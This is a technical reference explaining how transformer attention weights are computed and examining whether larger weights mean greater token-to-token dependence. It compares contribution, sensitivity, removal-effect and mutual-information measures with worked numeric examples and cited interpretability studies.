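# Attention Weights and Token-to-Token Dependence in Transformer Layers

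## What does a transformer layer compute, and what is an attention weight?

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, most often text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it became the foundation of modern large language models. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and consists of a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens' vectors. This mixing step is called attention. For every pair of tokens, it produces a number between zero and one, the attention weight, which scales what the second token contributes to the first.

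People who want to know why a language model produced a certain output often look at attention weights first. A large weight from "it" to "dog" naturally suggests that the model's handling of "it" depends on "dog". Judging how far that is true requires looking at a layer's arithmetic in some detail, because the weight is only one factor in a longer calculation.

### From tokens to attention weights

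A tokenizer first cuts the text up. Tokens can match whole words or smaller pieces, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The tokenizer of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, has a vocabulary of 201,088 of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A lookup table then turns each token into a vector of fixed length: 512 numbers in the 2017 base model, 2,880 in gpt-oss, and 16,384 in the largest model of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The vector that stands for a token at a given layer is the token's representation, also called its hidden state. (Most models also need some way to encode word order. The 2017 model added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each vector at the start.)

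A current layer first normalises each representation, rescaling it to a standard size so that training stays stable. The 2017 design normalised after each block of the layer, but modern models normalise before each block, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. We write x_i for the normalised representation of token i.

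Next comes attention proper, which happens in several parallel units called heads. Take one head. It has learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and it multiplies every representation by each of them:

- query of token i: q_i = x_i W_Q
- key of token j: k_j = x_j W_K
- value of token j: x_j W_V

The names suggest a lookup. The head matches the query of the token it is updating against the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and the values are what it fetches. The match is a dot product, scaled down:

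s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_h

This is the attention score of token j for token i, where d_h is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in both the 2017 base model and gpt-oss). The division is meant to keep longer vectors from producing larger scores. If the entries of q and k were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_h. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the next step into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. In this report, "attention score" always means s_ij, which can be negative and has no upper limit, although many papers use the term for the final weight.

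A model that learns by predicting the next token must not use later tokens, since those contain the answer. The causal mask enforces this by setting s_ij to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. Encoder models such as BERT, which researchers used for much of the early work on attention, have no causal mask and use text in both directions.

The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

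The denominator sums over every token that token i can attend to, including itself. Exponentials are never negative, so the weights aren't either, and dividing by the total makes the weights for token i sum to one. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose the text is "The cat sat", with one token per word, and the head is updating "sat". Let the scores be 0 for "The", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat" itself. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. In the usual shorthand, "sat" attends mostly to "cat". Each weight depends on all three scores, so a higher score for "cat" would shrink the other two weights even if their own scores stayed the same.

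### From weights to the output of a layer

The head now sums the values, each scaled by its weight, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, W_O, which brings it back to the full length of a representation. Since matrix multiplication is linear, the last multiplication can move inside the sum:

(Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V) W_O = Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_V W_O)

The bracket on the right involves token j alone. Call it v_j, the projected value vector, a name that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also use. The output of one head for token i is then

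o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

and nearly everything later in this reference goes back to this line. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it with the constant offset (the bias) that some models add to the value. The offset goes into v_j and the form stays the same.

Suppose the projected value vectors in this example are (1, 1) for "The", (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "sat". The output is then 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) = (0.76, 0.33).

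The matrices W_Q and W_K are used only to compute the weight, and W_V and W_O only to compute v_j. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded from this, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, that where a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. Within one head, v_j is the same vector for every receiving token, and only its weight differs.

A layer has many heads, each with its own weights. The 2017 base model had eight. Vaswani and colleagues said they used more than one because a single head averages over positions and so blurs them. They also tested other numbers of heads while holding the amount of computation constant. On BLEU, a standard score for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one, a single head reached 24.9, eight and sixteen heads both reached 25.8, and thirty-two heads reached 25.4.

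Their paper describes the combination of heads as a concatenation: write the heads' weighted sums of values end to end as one long vector, and multiply that by one large output matrix. This looks as though it might blend the heads together in some complicated way. It doesn't. Let y_i^(h) be the weighted sum of values from head h, and cut the large matrix into horizontal blocks, one per head. Multiplying out gives

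[y_i^(1), …, y_i^(H)] W_O = Σ_h y_i^(h) W_O^(h) = Σ_h o_i^(h)

so the attention output of a layer is the plain sum of its heads' outputs, or, with both sums written out, Σ_h Σ_j a_ij^(h) v_j^(h). Elhage and colleagues point out that engineers favour the concatenated version because one big multiplication runs faster on hardware, and that the two are mathematically equivalent. The sum also survives a common economy in current models. In gpt-oss, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, but each query head still has its own weights and its own block of the output matrix.

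A residual connection then adds the attention output to the unnormalised vector that token i had when it entered the layer. Attention therefore updates the token's vector rather than replacing it.

After another normalisation, the feed-forward block multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back through a second residual connection. It handles each position separately with the same matrices, so it moves no information between tokens.

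Attention is the only step in the layer where one token's vector can affect another's. When a_ij is exactly zero in every head, token j does not affect token i in that layer. The causal mask makes a_ij zero for every token j that comes after token i.

### Where current models depart from this layer

Some recent models don't fully fit the description above, which matters when reading their attention weights. In gpt-oss, every head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which OpenAI says lets the head attend to no token. The weights over real tokens then sum to less than one. If the extra term were 1 in the example above, the three weights for "sat" would sum to about 0.92. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash has the same feature. The gpt-oss layers also alternate between full attention and attention within a 128-token window, outside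 which every weight is zero.

Other designs drop the softmax from most of their layers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 48 layers, of which 12 use softmax attention and 36 use linear attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text and has no softmax weight for each pair of tokens. In a hybrid model like this, attention weights therefore describe only some of the layers. Solar Open 2 also multiplies the output of each softmax head by a gate that depends on the query, so a head whose weights sum to one can still have an output near zero. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 documented releases from 14 model families and finds growing use of designs that alternate kinds of layer, although explicit retrieval of individual tokens persists in the strongest open-weight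 models.

### The claim, and where it came from

This report examines the claim that the larger a_ij is, the more token i depends on token j. "Depends" can mean several things, which the next section separates. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues stated one version of the claim as the assumption behind a line of research: an input with a larger attention weight contributes more to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) still call the analysis of attention weights a standard approach to tracing the flow of information in language models, but they argue against relying on it.

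The idea that attention weights measure how much information moves between tokens is plausible, because attention is the only route between tokens within a layer. The weights also look like percentages, since they are non-negative and sum to one, so a reader can easily take 0.67 to mean that "cat" accounts for two thirds of something. The model already computes them, and they can be shown as a grid with receiving tokens down one side, supplying tokens along the other, and each square shaded by weight.

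Plots of attention weights are older than the transformer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a translation system from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Earlier systems of this type compressed the source sentence into a single vector. Theirs kept one vector per source word and, for each French word it produced, took a weighted sum of those vectors, with weights from a softmax. They wrote that the weight "reflects the importance" of a source vector for the next output word, and they plotted the weights for four sentences, with English along one axis and French along the other. Most of the large weights fell on the diagonal. At "European Economic Area" they correctly ran in reverse order, because the French is "zone économique européenne".

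Such plots were persuasive because anyone who knows both languages can check them. They showed that the weights agreed with a bilingual reader's intuition, which is roughly how the paper's abstract puts it, but they didn't show that the system would have translated differently without the large weights drawn as bright squares. Also, the vector for each source word held information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words, so a weight on the position of "Area" applied to information about other words as well.

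Vaswani and colleagues carried the practice over to the transformer. They mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and gave examples in an appendix. In one, several heads link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads have sharp weights from the word "its", and the caption says only that they are "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a pronoun refers to.

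### One weight per head and per layer

All of those transformer pictures come from layer 5 of 6, and the one for "its" uses two heads out of eight. Bahdanau and colleagues did not have to choose a layer or head, because their system had a single weight for each pair of source and output words. A transformer has one for each pair of tokens in every head of every layer. The encoder of the 2017 base model, which processes the source sentence, produces 6 × 8 = 48 attention maps for one sentence. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, produces 144. The three Llama 3 models produce 1,024 (32 layers of 32 heads), 5,120 (80 layers of 64) and 16,128 (126 layers of 128).

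Attention maps differ greatly between heads. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) built a tool that displays the maps of GPT-2 small as a grid of thumbnails, and measured attention patterns over thousands of Wikipedia sentences. One head in layer 9 puts 43% of its attention on nouns, compared with a mean of 21% across all heads. Some heads in the first layer attend mostly to the current token, while another spreads its weight almost evenly over the preceding tokens.

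A single map can also mislead about the kind of pattern it shows. Vig and Belinkov measured how often attention links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The highest-scoring head, in layer 4, put 42% of its attention on such pairs. But this head just attends to the previous token, which is why its weights varied less between sentences than any other head's, and neighbouring tokens in their texts have a 42% chance of being grammatically related anyway. Someone who saw only one of its maps next to a parsed sentence could easily think the head tracks grammar.

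Averaging the maps avoids the choice of head, but the average may not describe any of the heads. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0, the average is 0.45. The average is also lopsided in GPT-2 small, where 57% of all attention goes to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads the figure is above 97%. Vig and Belinkov judged attention to this token (now called an attention sink) uninformative and excluded it from their results, so even their corpus-wide figures depend on which weights they counted.

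## What does it mean for one token to depend on another?

Nobody can check whether token i depends more on token j when a_ij is larger without first deciding what "depends" means. Researchers have used the word, and close relatives such as "importance" and "influence", for at least four different quantities:

- contribution: the part of token i's output that token j added
- sensitivity: how much that output changes for a very small change in token j's representation
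- removal effect: how much the output changes when someone takes token j away
- statistical dependence: how much knowing token j's representation helps to predict token i's, over many texts

Contribution, sensitivity and removal effect each have a value for a single text. Statistical dependence is defined only across multiple texts, because each representation takes only one value in a single text. The four measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of tokens, and one head with three tokens is enough to produce most of these conflicts.

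### Contribution

The output of a head is the sum o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, so token j added exactly the vector a_ij v_j. Finding it takes no experiment and no approximation. To compare tokens, though, we want one number per token, and there are several ways to boil a vector down to a number. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how far the vector reaches in the direction of the output, as a fraction of the output's own length:

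c_ij = (o_i · a_ij v_j) / |o_i|²

Token j's contribution share in the attention output o_i is (a_ij v_j · o_i) / |o_i|². The shares of all tokens sum to one because the vectors a_ij v_j add up to o_i, so the numerators add up to o_i · o_i = |o_i|².

Unlike an attention weight, a share can be negative or greater than one. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and their projected value vectors are (3, 0) and (−1, 0). The output is (1, 0), and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The second token's contribution points in the opposite direction to the output, so the first token's contribution has to be larger than the output to offset it.

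The shares can become very large when the vectors nearly cancel, because |o_i|² is then close to zero. A token whose vector is at right angles to the output gets a share of zero, even though it added something. The share also depends on which output it is measured against. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compute it against both the output of one head and the sum of all heads in the layer, and the same token can have a positive share of one and a negative share of the other.

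Contribution describes only the forward pass that was run, so it doesn't show what would have happened if token j had been different.

### Sensitivity

For that, the natural tool is the derivative. Both x_j and o_i are vectors, so the derivative of one with respect to the other is a matrix, the Jacobian block

J_ij = ∂o_i / ∂x_j

Each entry of J_ij is the rate at which one number in o_i changes as one number in x_j changes. If x_j shifts by a small vector δ, then o_i shifts by approximately J_ij δ. Sensitivity is the norm |J_ij|, usually the spectral norm, which is the largest shift in o_i per unit of shift in x_j over all directions of δ.

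A small change in x_j affects o_i by two routes. It changes what token j supplies, through the value, and it changes how much weight every token receives, through the key. (A later section works out both terms.)

Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse. Let y = x_1 + 10 x_2, with x_1 = 100 and x_2 = 1. Then x_1 contributes 100 of the total of 110, but y is ten times as sensitive to x_2. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects to gradients because they leave out the size of the input they multiply. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to take the dot product of the gradient and the input. In this example, that gives 100 for x_1 and 10 for x_2, which are their contributions. The results equal the contributions only because y is linear.

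The terms used in the literature add to the confusion. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses gradients to score how much a hidden representation draws on each input token, then divides each score by the total over all tokens so that the scores lie between 0 and 1. The paper calls the result a contribution, but this report calls it a relative sensitivity.

Researchers often measure sensitivity across an entire model rather than one head. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) take the Jacobian J of the model's last hidden state with respect to each input token. Computing all of J would take one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients) for every dimension of the hidden state. They instead choose a direction v in the hidden state and compute only |vᵀJ|, which takes a single backward pass for all the tokens together. For each token, |vᵀJ| is the largest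 shift along v that a small perturbation of fixed size to that token can cause.

They use three choices of v: one for the score of a particular next word, one for the whole predicted distribution, and one for how confident the prediction is. Using the first on LLaMA-3.2 1B, they traced a prediction that someone was a "liberal" to the input token "Columbia", and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South". A different v can rank the tokens in the same text differently, so the output's sensitivity to a token isn't fully defined until someone specifies which feature of the output to measure.

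Derivatives only describe tiny changes. Suppose token j's score is 20 and the only other token's score is 0. The softmax gives token j almost all the weight, and lowering its score to 19.9 barely changes this, so the part of the derivative that comes through the weight is almost zero. But removing token j raises the other token's weight from almost zero to one.

### Removal effect

There are two common ways of taking a token away from a head. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes value zeroing, which sets token j's value to the zero vector and leaves all the queries, keys and attention weights as they were. The term for token j drops out of the sum, and the output changes by

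−a_ij v_j

with size a_ij |v_j|. (Setting a_ij to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the other weights, has the same effect on o_i.) The change is the contribution vector with its sign reversed, so within one head value zeroing and contribution stay close together. In the paper itself, the altered sum then runs through the rest of the layer, and the score is the cosine distance between the altered and the original output of the whole layer.

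The other way is masking, which sets the score s_ij to minus infinity, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. The weights must still sum to one, so the softmax hands token j's weight to the remaining tokens. Each of their weights grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a_ij), which makes the new output

(o_i − a_ij v_j) / (1 − a_ij)

Subtract the old output o_i, put everything over the common denominator, and the change is

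a_ij (o_i − v_j) / (1 − a_ij)

This holds whenever a_ij is less than one, because some other token can then receive the weight. It also holds for models like gpt-oss that have an extra term in the softmax denominator, because that term behaves like one more token whose value is zero.

Much of the recent interest in this formula comes from engineering. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the example of Phi-3-mini, whose cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 48 GB, compared with roughly 7 GB for the model's weights. An obvious way to save memory is to delete some tokens from the cache. Deleting a token is equivalent to masking it, because no later token attends to it and the softmax redistributes its attention weight. Zhang and colleagues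 prove the formula above and use it to rank tokens. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, also derive the formula, carry it through the output matrix, and trace the algebra to an earlier method called CAOTE.

The formula includes both the attention weight and the distance between v_j and the output o_i, so if v_j = o_i, masking token j has no effect at any weight. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) therefore concludes that a token matters only if its weight is non-negligible and its value differs meaningfully from the current output.

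Masking a token can leave a head's output unchanged even when that token has an attention weight of 0.9. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and projected value vectors of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0), the output is (1, 0). Masking the first token gives the other two a weight of 0.5 each, and the output is still (1, 0). But setting the first token's value to zero without changing the weights reduces the output to (0.1, 0).

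Masking can also change the output when value zeroing does not. If v_j is the zero vector, value zeroing has no effect and the contribution share is zero, but masking token j raises the other tokens' weights and changes the output by a_ij/(1 − a_ij) times o_i. With a weight of 0.9, the change is nine times as long as the original output.

Value zeroing and masking both amount to replacing v_j with another vector. If the attention weights stay fixed, replacing v_j with any vector r changes the output by a_ij (r − v_j). Value zeroing uses r = 0, and masking gives the same output as setting r to the weighted average of the other tokens' values. There is no neutral way to compute what the head would have produced "without" token j, because every method requires choosing a replacement for v_j, even if that replacement is zero.

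*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* holds the attention weights fixed to measure how information mixes under the pattern that the model actually produced. Deleting a token's representation would change the queries and keys, and therefore the pattern. Someone who wants to shrink a cache needs a measure that lets the weights change, because the real system will redistribute the weight and fixed weights would predict the wrong output.

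### Three tokens, three rankings

Now take one head that attends to three tokens with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the projected value vectors are (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The output is

0.7 × (0.1, 0) + 0.2 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.47, 0.10)

and |o_i|² is 0.231. The share of the first token is 0.47 × 0.07 / 0.231, or about 0.14. Its value-zeroing effect is the length of (0.07, 0). Masking it leaves weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the other two tokens and an output of (1.33, 0.33), which is 0.89 away from the original. The same steps for the other tokens give:

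| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Projected value vector | (0.1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Contribution share | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Value-zeroing effect | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Masking effect | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The most attended token ranks second by contribution share, last by value zeroing and first by masking. (Sensitivity has no row because it depends on the head's learned matrices, which the example leaves open.)

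Token 1 has a large weight but a tiny value, so zeroing its value barely changes the output. But it receives 70% of the attention, and when masking frees that weight, token 2's much larger value dominates the output. Tokens 1 and 3 also rank in opposite orders under the contribution share and value zeroing, although both measures start from the same vector a_ij v_j. Token 3 supplies the output's entire second coordinate, but the output points mostly along the first, so the projection counts little of what token 3 added.

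The attention weights rank the three tokens in the same order as masking does, but they put first the token that matters least under value zeroing. These numbers are made up, so they show only that the rankings can differ, not how often they do in a trained model. That possibility matters when interpreting experiments. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their contribution shares against attention weights by setting the projected value vectors of selected tokens to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. Contribution shares did better. Within a head, zeroing removes exactly the vector the share comes from, so one would expect this test to suit contribution shares better than a masking test would, and a masking test could give a different result.

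Removing several tokens at once complicates matters further. With value zeroing, the changes to the head's output simply add up. With masking they don't. Zhang and colleagues show that masking a set of tokens with total weight A changes the output by

Σ_j a_ij (o_i − v_j) / (1 − A)

where the sum runs over the masked tokens. Mask tokens 1 and 2 of the example together, and only token 3 is left, so the output becomes (0, 1), a change of 1.02. Adding up the two changes from masking them separately predicts a change of only 0.55.

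For this reason, finding the set of tokens whose deletion does the least damage is a combinatorial problem, which Zhang and colleagues prove is NP-hard. They score tokens one at a time instead. On subsets small enough to try every combination, deleting the tokens they picked disturbed the output by a median of at most 1.16 times the smallest achievable amount in each of three models. They drew those subsets from candidates for deletion, which typically have low weights, so 1 − A stays close to one. The result is weaker evidence about heavily attended tokens.

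### Statistical dependence

Everything so far concerns what a head did, or would have done, with one text. Statistical dependence is a property of a whole collection of texts. The standard measure is mutual information, which Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, write as

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. X could be the representation of token j and Y that of token i, since both vary from text to text. If the two are independent, P(x, y) equals P(x) P(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Hidden states are continuous vectors, so in practice researchers have to estimate the quantity from samples.

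Measuring dependence also requires choosing which two variables to compare. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) pairs the identity of an input token with that token's representation at each layer. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) pairs hidden states with the model's final output. Neither compares the representations of two tokens within a layer, and a result for one pairing doesn't necessarily hold for another.

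Three cases show how far mutual information can part ways with the other measures.

Suppose that token j has the same projected value vector in every text, and that token i always gives it a large weight. This vector can make up most of token i's output, and zeroing or masking it can change the output a lot. But a vector that never varies can't help predict anything, so its mutual information with the output is zero. Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which comes from the variation that actually occurs, from potential influence, which one could achieve by setting a variable to values it rarely or never takes. Mutual information measures factual influence, so it can be zero even when token j has a lot of potential influence.

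Real models come close to this case. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in a model's hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly vary with the text. In LLaMA2-7B, a short passage has about 40,000 hidden-state numbers at each layer, and at most four of them are this large. They occur at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Later layers concentrate their attention on those tokens. The tokens then add nearly the same values to the attention output for every receiving token, and similar values from one input to the next, much like a constant offset.

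Sun and colleagues then overwrote these few numbers at the layer where they first appear. When they set them to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia text. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary-sized numbers did not hurt performance. But when they set the large ones to their average over 100 text sequences, accuracy was 68.94% and perplexity stayed at 5.47.

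So the model can't work without these numbers, but it makes almost no use of how they vary between texts. Sun and colleagues edited hidden states rather than projected value vectors, but the same choice of r arises. When a value is replaced with zero, the removal effect includes the loss of any constant contribution it made. Replacing it with its average keeps that constant part and removes only the variation, so a removal effect measured against the average is much closer to statistical dependence than one measured against zero.

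The second case is the reverse. In a collection of texts of the form "Hello X, goodbye X", X is one of eight equally common names, each a single token. Straight after the lookup table, before any attention, the vectors at the two name positions determine each other completely, so their mutual information is 3 bits, the maximum for eight names. But the model computed neither vector from the other, so changing one by hand leaves the other unchanged. Contribution, sensitivity and removal effect between the two positions are all zero.

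The two vectors match because the writer used the same name twice. Janzing and colleagues reject mutual information as a general measure of influence because a common cause can make X and Y statistically dependent when neither affects the other. They accept it where X's influence on Y is the only source of the dependence. Language is far from meeting that condition. "New" and "York" appear together so often that their vectors are already dependent when they enter the first layer.

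The third case is exclusive-or (XOR), the function that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. An example is a set of sentences in which a judge "did" or "didn't" either "accept" or "reject" an appeal, with all four combinations equally common. Either word alone leaves the odds that the appeal was accepted at fifty-fifty, so it has zero mutual information with the answer, even though changing only that word always changes the answer. The two words together provide the full bit needed to know whether the appeal was accepted.

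A transformer layer can compute this. Let a head give a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens, whose values are single numbers x and z, each 0 or 1. The output o is then 0, 0.5 or 1. The feed-forward block can turn it into

max(0, 2o) − 2 max(0, 2o − 1)

which is 0 for o = 0, 1 for o = 0.5 and 0 for o = 1, in other words the XOR of x and z. Right after the head, x still shares half a bit with o, since knowing x rules out one of the three possible outputs. After the feed-forward block, x shares nothing with the result, even though the result always depends on x. Anyone who searched for dependence by testing one token at a time, with no regard to the others, would find none.

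Conditional mutual information fixes this failure. It measures how much information X provides about Y once Z is known, and for XOR it gives a full bit. But it fails when X is a copy of Z. Janzing and colleagues point out that X then adds no information beyond Z, so the measure is zero even if Y gets all its information from X. This is a realistic concern for language models because text often repeats itself.

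### Which measure fits which question

Contribution is the right measure of what a head wrote into token i's vector on a particular text. Sensitivity suits questions about how a slight change in a representation would propagate. It is a poor guide to the effect of replacing one word with another, because the two words' vectors may be far apart. An engineer who plans to delete tokens from a cache needs the masking effect of the whole set together. Statistical dependence suits questions about what an observer could infer about one token from another's representation, whether or not the model moved any information between them.

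When people ask whether a model "used" a piece of text, they usually mean something like a removal effect. But the removal effects above cover one head in one layer, and token j's information may have reached token i through other heads or layers. A small removal effect in a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocks attention between chosen positions to find out where a model picks up a fact. The paper warns that the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer, so it blocks a range of layers at a time, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

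None of these measures is right for every purpose. Janzing and colleagues came about as close as anyone to arguing for a single best measure of causal strength. They set out five postulates and showed that several popular measures violate them, but they wrote that they "do not claim" every reasonable measure should satisfy the postulates. Attention weights could track one kind of dependence well and another badly, so the claim that a larger weight means more dependence needs a separate test for each kind.

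## How much of a token's contribution does its attention weight predict?

The attention weight is one of three factors in a token's contribution share. The share is the dot product of o_i and a_ij v_j, divided by |o_i|². A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which gives

c_ij = a_ij × (|v_j| / |o_i|) × cos(o_i, v_j)

The second factor is the relative norm, the length of token j's projected value vector, v_j, divided by the length of the output. The third is alignment, which is 1 when v_j points the same way as the output, 0 when the two are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is larger. In the three-token example above, the most attended token had a share of only 0.14 because its relative norm was 0.21, even though its alignment was close to 1.

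### When the weight is enough

For one head and one receiving token, |o_i| is the same for every j. The weight alone therefore suffices if |v_j| cos(o_i, v_j) is also the same for every j. The shares are then proportional to the weights, and since both sum to one, they are equal to the weights. Equal norms and equal alignment together guarantee this. (A long, badly aligned vector could also match a short, well aligned one, but only by coincidence.)

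Equal alignment is hard to satisfy because the output is a weighted sum of the value vectors and leans towards the heavily weighted ones. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their projected value vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The dot product of v_j with the output is then a_ij, so each token's share is proportional to the square of its weight. The shares are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the weights rank the tokens correctly but understate the ratios between their shares.

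If the vectors have equal length and every pair has the same cosine r, the share is proportional to

a_ij (r + (1 − r) a_ij)

A token's share equals its weight when r = 1 and is proportional to the square of its weight when r = 0, as in the example. For any r from 0 to 1, a larger weight means a larger share. So weights can correctly rank tokens by share under looser conditions than are needed to predict the size of each share.

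Some real heads are fairly close to this idealised case. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured value vectors in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. Apart from the attention sink, the tokens in a given head had value vectors of nearly the same length. The median cosine between two of these vectors was about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral and about 0.4 in Gemma. With r = 0.1, a token with a weight of 0.3 has almost six times the share of a token with a weight of 0.1.

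This suggests that the weight should order the non-sink tokens within a head fairly well. But with a median cosine of 0.1, many pairs could still have negative cosines, which can change the order. Mudarisov and colleagues measured the vectors before the output matrix W_O is applied, and W_O can change both their lengths and the angles between them. *KVCompose* (2025), a paper on shrinking the KV cache, reports much less uniform lengths, which vary by nearly two orders of magnitude across tokens. Sinks or differences between heads might account for some of that range, and differences between heads don't affect the ranking within one head.

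### From weights to lengths to directions

Researchers added the missing factors one at a time. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing a_ij with |a_ij v_j|, the length of the vector that token j adds. They tested this method, which they called norm-based analysis, on BERT with 992 Wikipedia sequences. Within a head, the standard deviation of |v_j| was on average 22% of the mean. In the head with the most variation, |v_j| ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

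For ordinary words, the weight was almost unrelated to the length of the vector it scaled (rank correlation −0.06). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.69 for [SEP], a marker that separates passages in BERT's input. So when a [SEP] token received a large weight, its vector was usually short, and it contributed much less than you would expect from its weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words from common to rare and found that this rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the norm but only 0.06 with the attention weight. Without punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Common words in BERT therefore add less mainly because their vectors are short, which an attention map doesn't show.

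Their second experiment used a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight, or with the largest norm |a_ij v_j|, and compared the results with hand-marked pairs. In the best layer, averaged over five training runs, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for norms. A standard word-alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%.

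Those figures pair the German word with the English word that the model had just received as input. When Kobayashi and colleagues paired it instead with the English word that the model was about to produce, the error rates rose to 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for norms. The choice of English word therefore changed the error rates far more than the switch from weights to norms did. The hand-marked pairs record what a bilingual reader considers a translation, so the norms' closer agreement with them is only indirect evidence about what the model used.

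A norm also can't show whether vectors cancel. If two tokens add long vectors in opposite directions, both have large norms while their sum is zero. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measured how close each token's vector comes to the output. Written for a single head, the distance is

d_ij = |o_i − a_ij v_j|₁

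where |·|₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score of token j is max(0, |o_i|₁ − d_ij), divided by the total of these values over all tokens. Their full version uses the output of the whole attention block, including all heads, the residual connection and the normalisation after it. They preferred absolute values to the ordinary length because a few entries in these vectors are very large, and squaring would let those entries dominate.

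The vector o_i − a_ij v_j is exactly the head's output after value zeroing, so the score measures how much the output shrinks when token j's value is set to zero. If the output grows instead, token j's contribution was offsetting those of the other tokens, and the score is zero.

Ferrando and colleagues compared distances with norms on BERT and two related models, using three sets of reviews and a grammar task. They chained the scores from all layers to rank the input words, then deleted the top-ranked words, or kept only those, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. With the same chaining for both measures, and ordinary length instead of absolute values, distances did better in all 24 comparisons. For example, on BERT and short film reviews, deleting the words that distances ranked highest lowered the probability by an average of 0.30, compared with 0.13 for norms.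 This is good evidence that direction matters, although a test of chained scores doesn't isolate what happens in any one layer.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that a distance cannot separate tokens that support the output from tokens that oppose it. The objection applies to the version they describe, which leaves out the attention weight. The 2022 score does separate the two, but it gives opposing tokens zero whether they oppose the output slightly or strongly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own measure, the contribution share (which they call a contribution weight), keeps both the sign and the size.

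### How much the weight explains in LLaMA-3.1-8B

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the share's variation each of its factors accounts for in a trained model. They ran LLaMA-3.1-8B on 32 texts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and fit regressions that predicted the share from one factor or the product of two. Each regression used five million sampled values and a single slope for all the data. They evaluated each regression by its R², the fraction of the variance in the shares that it explains on held-out data.

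| Predictor | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
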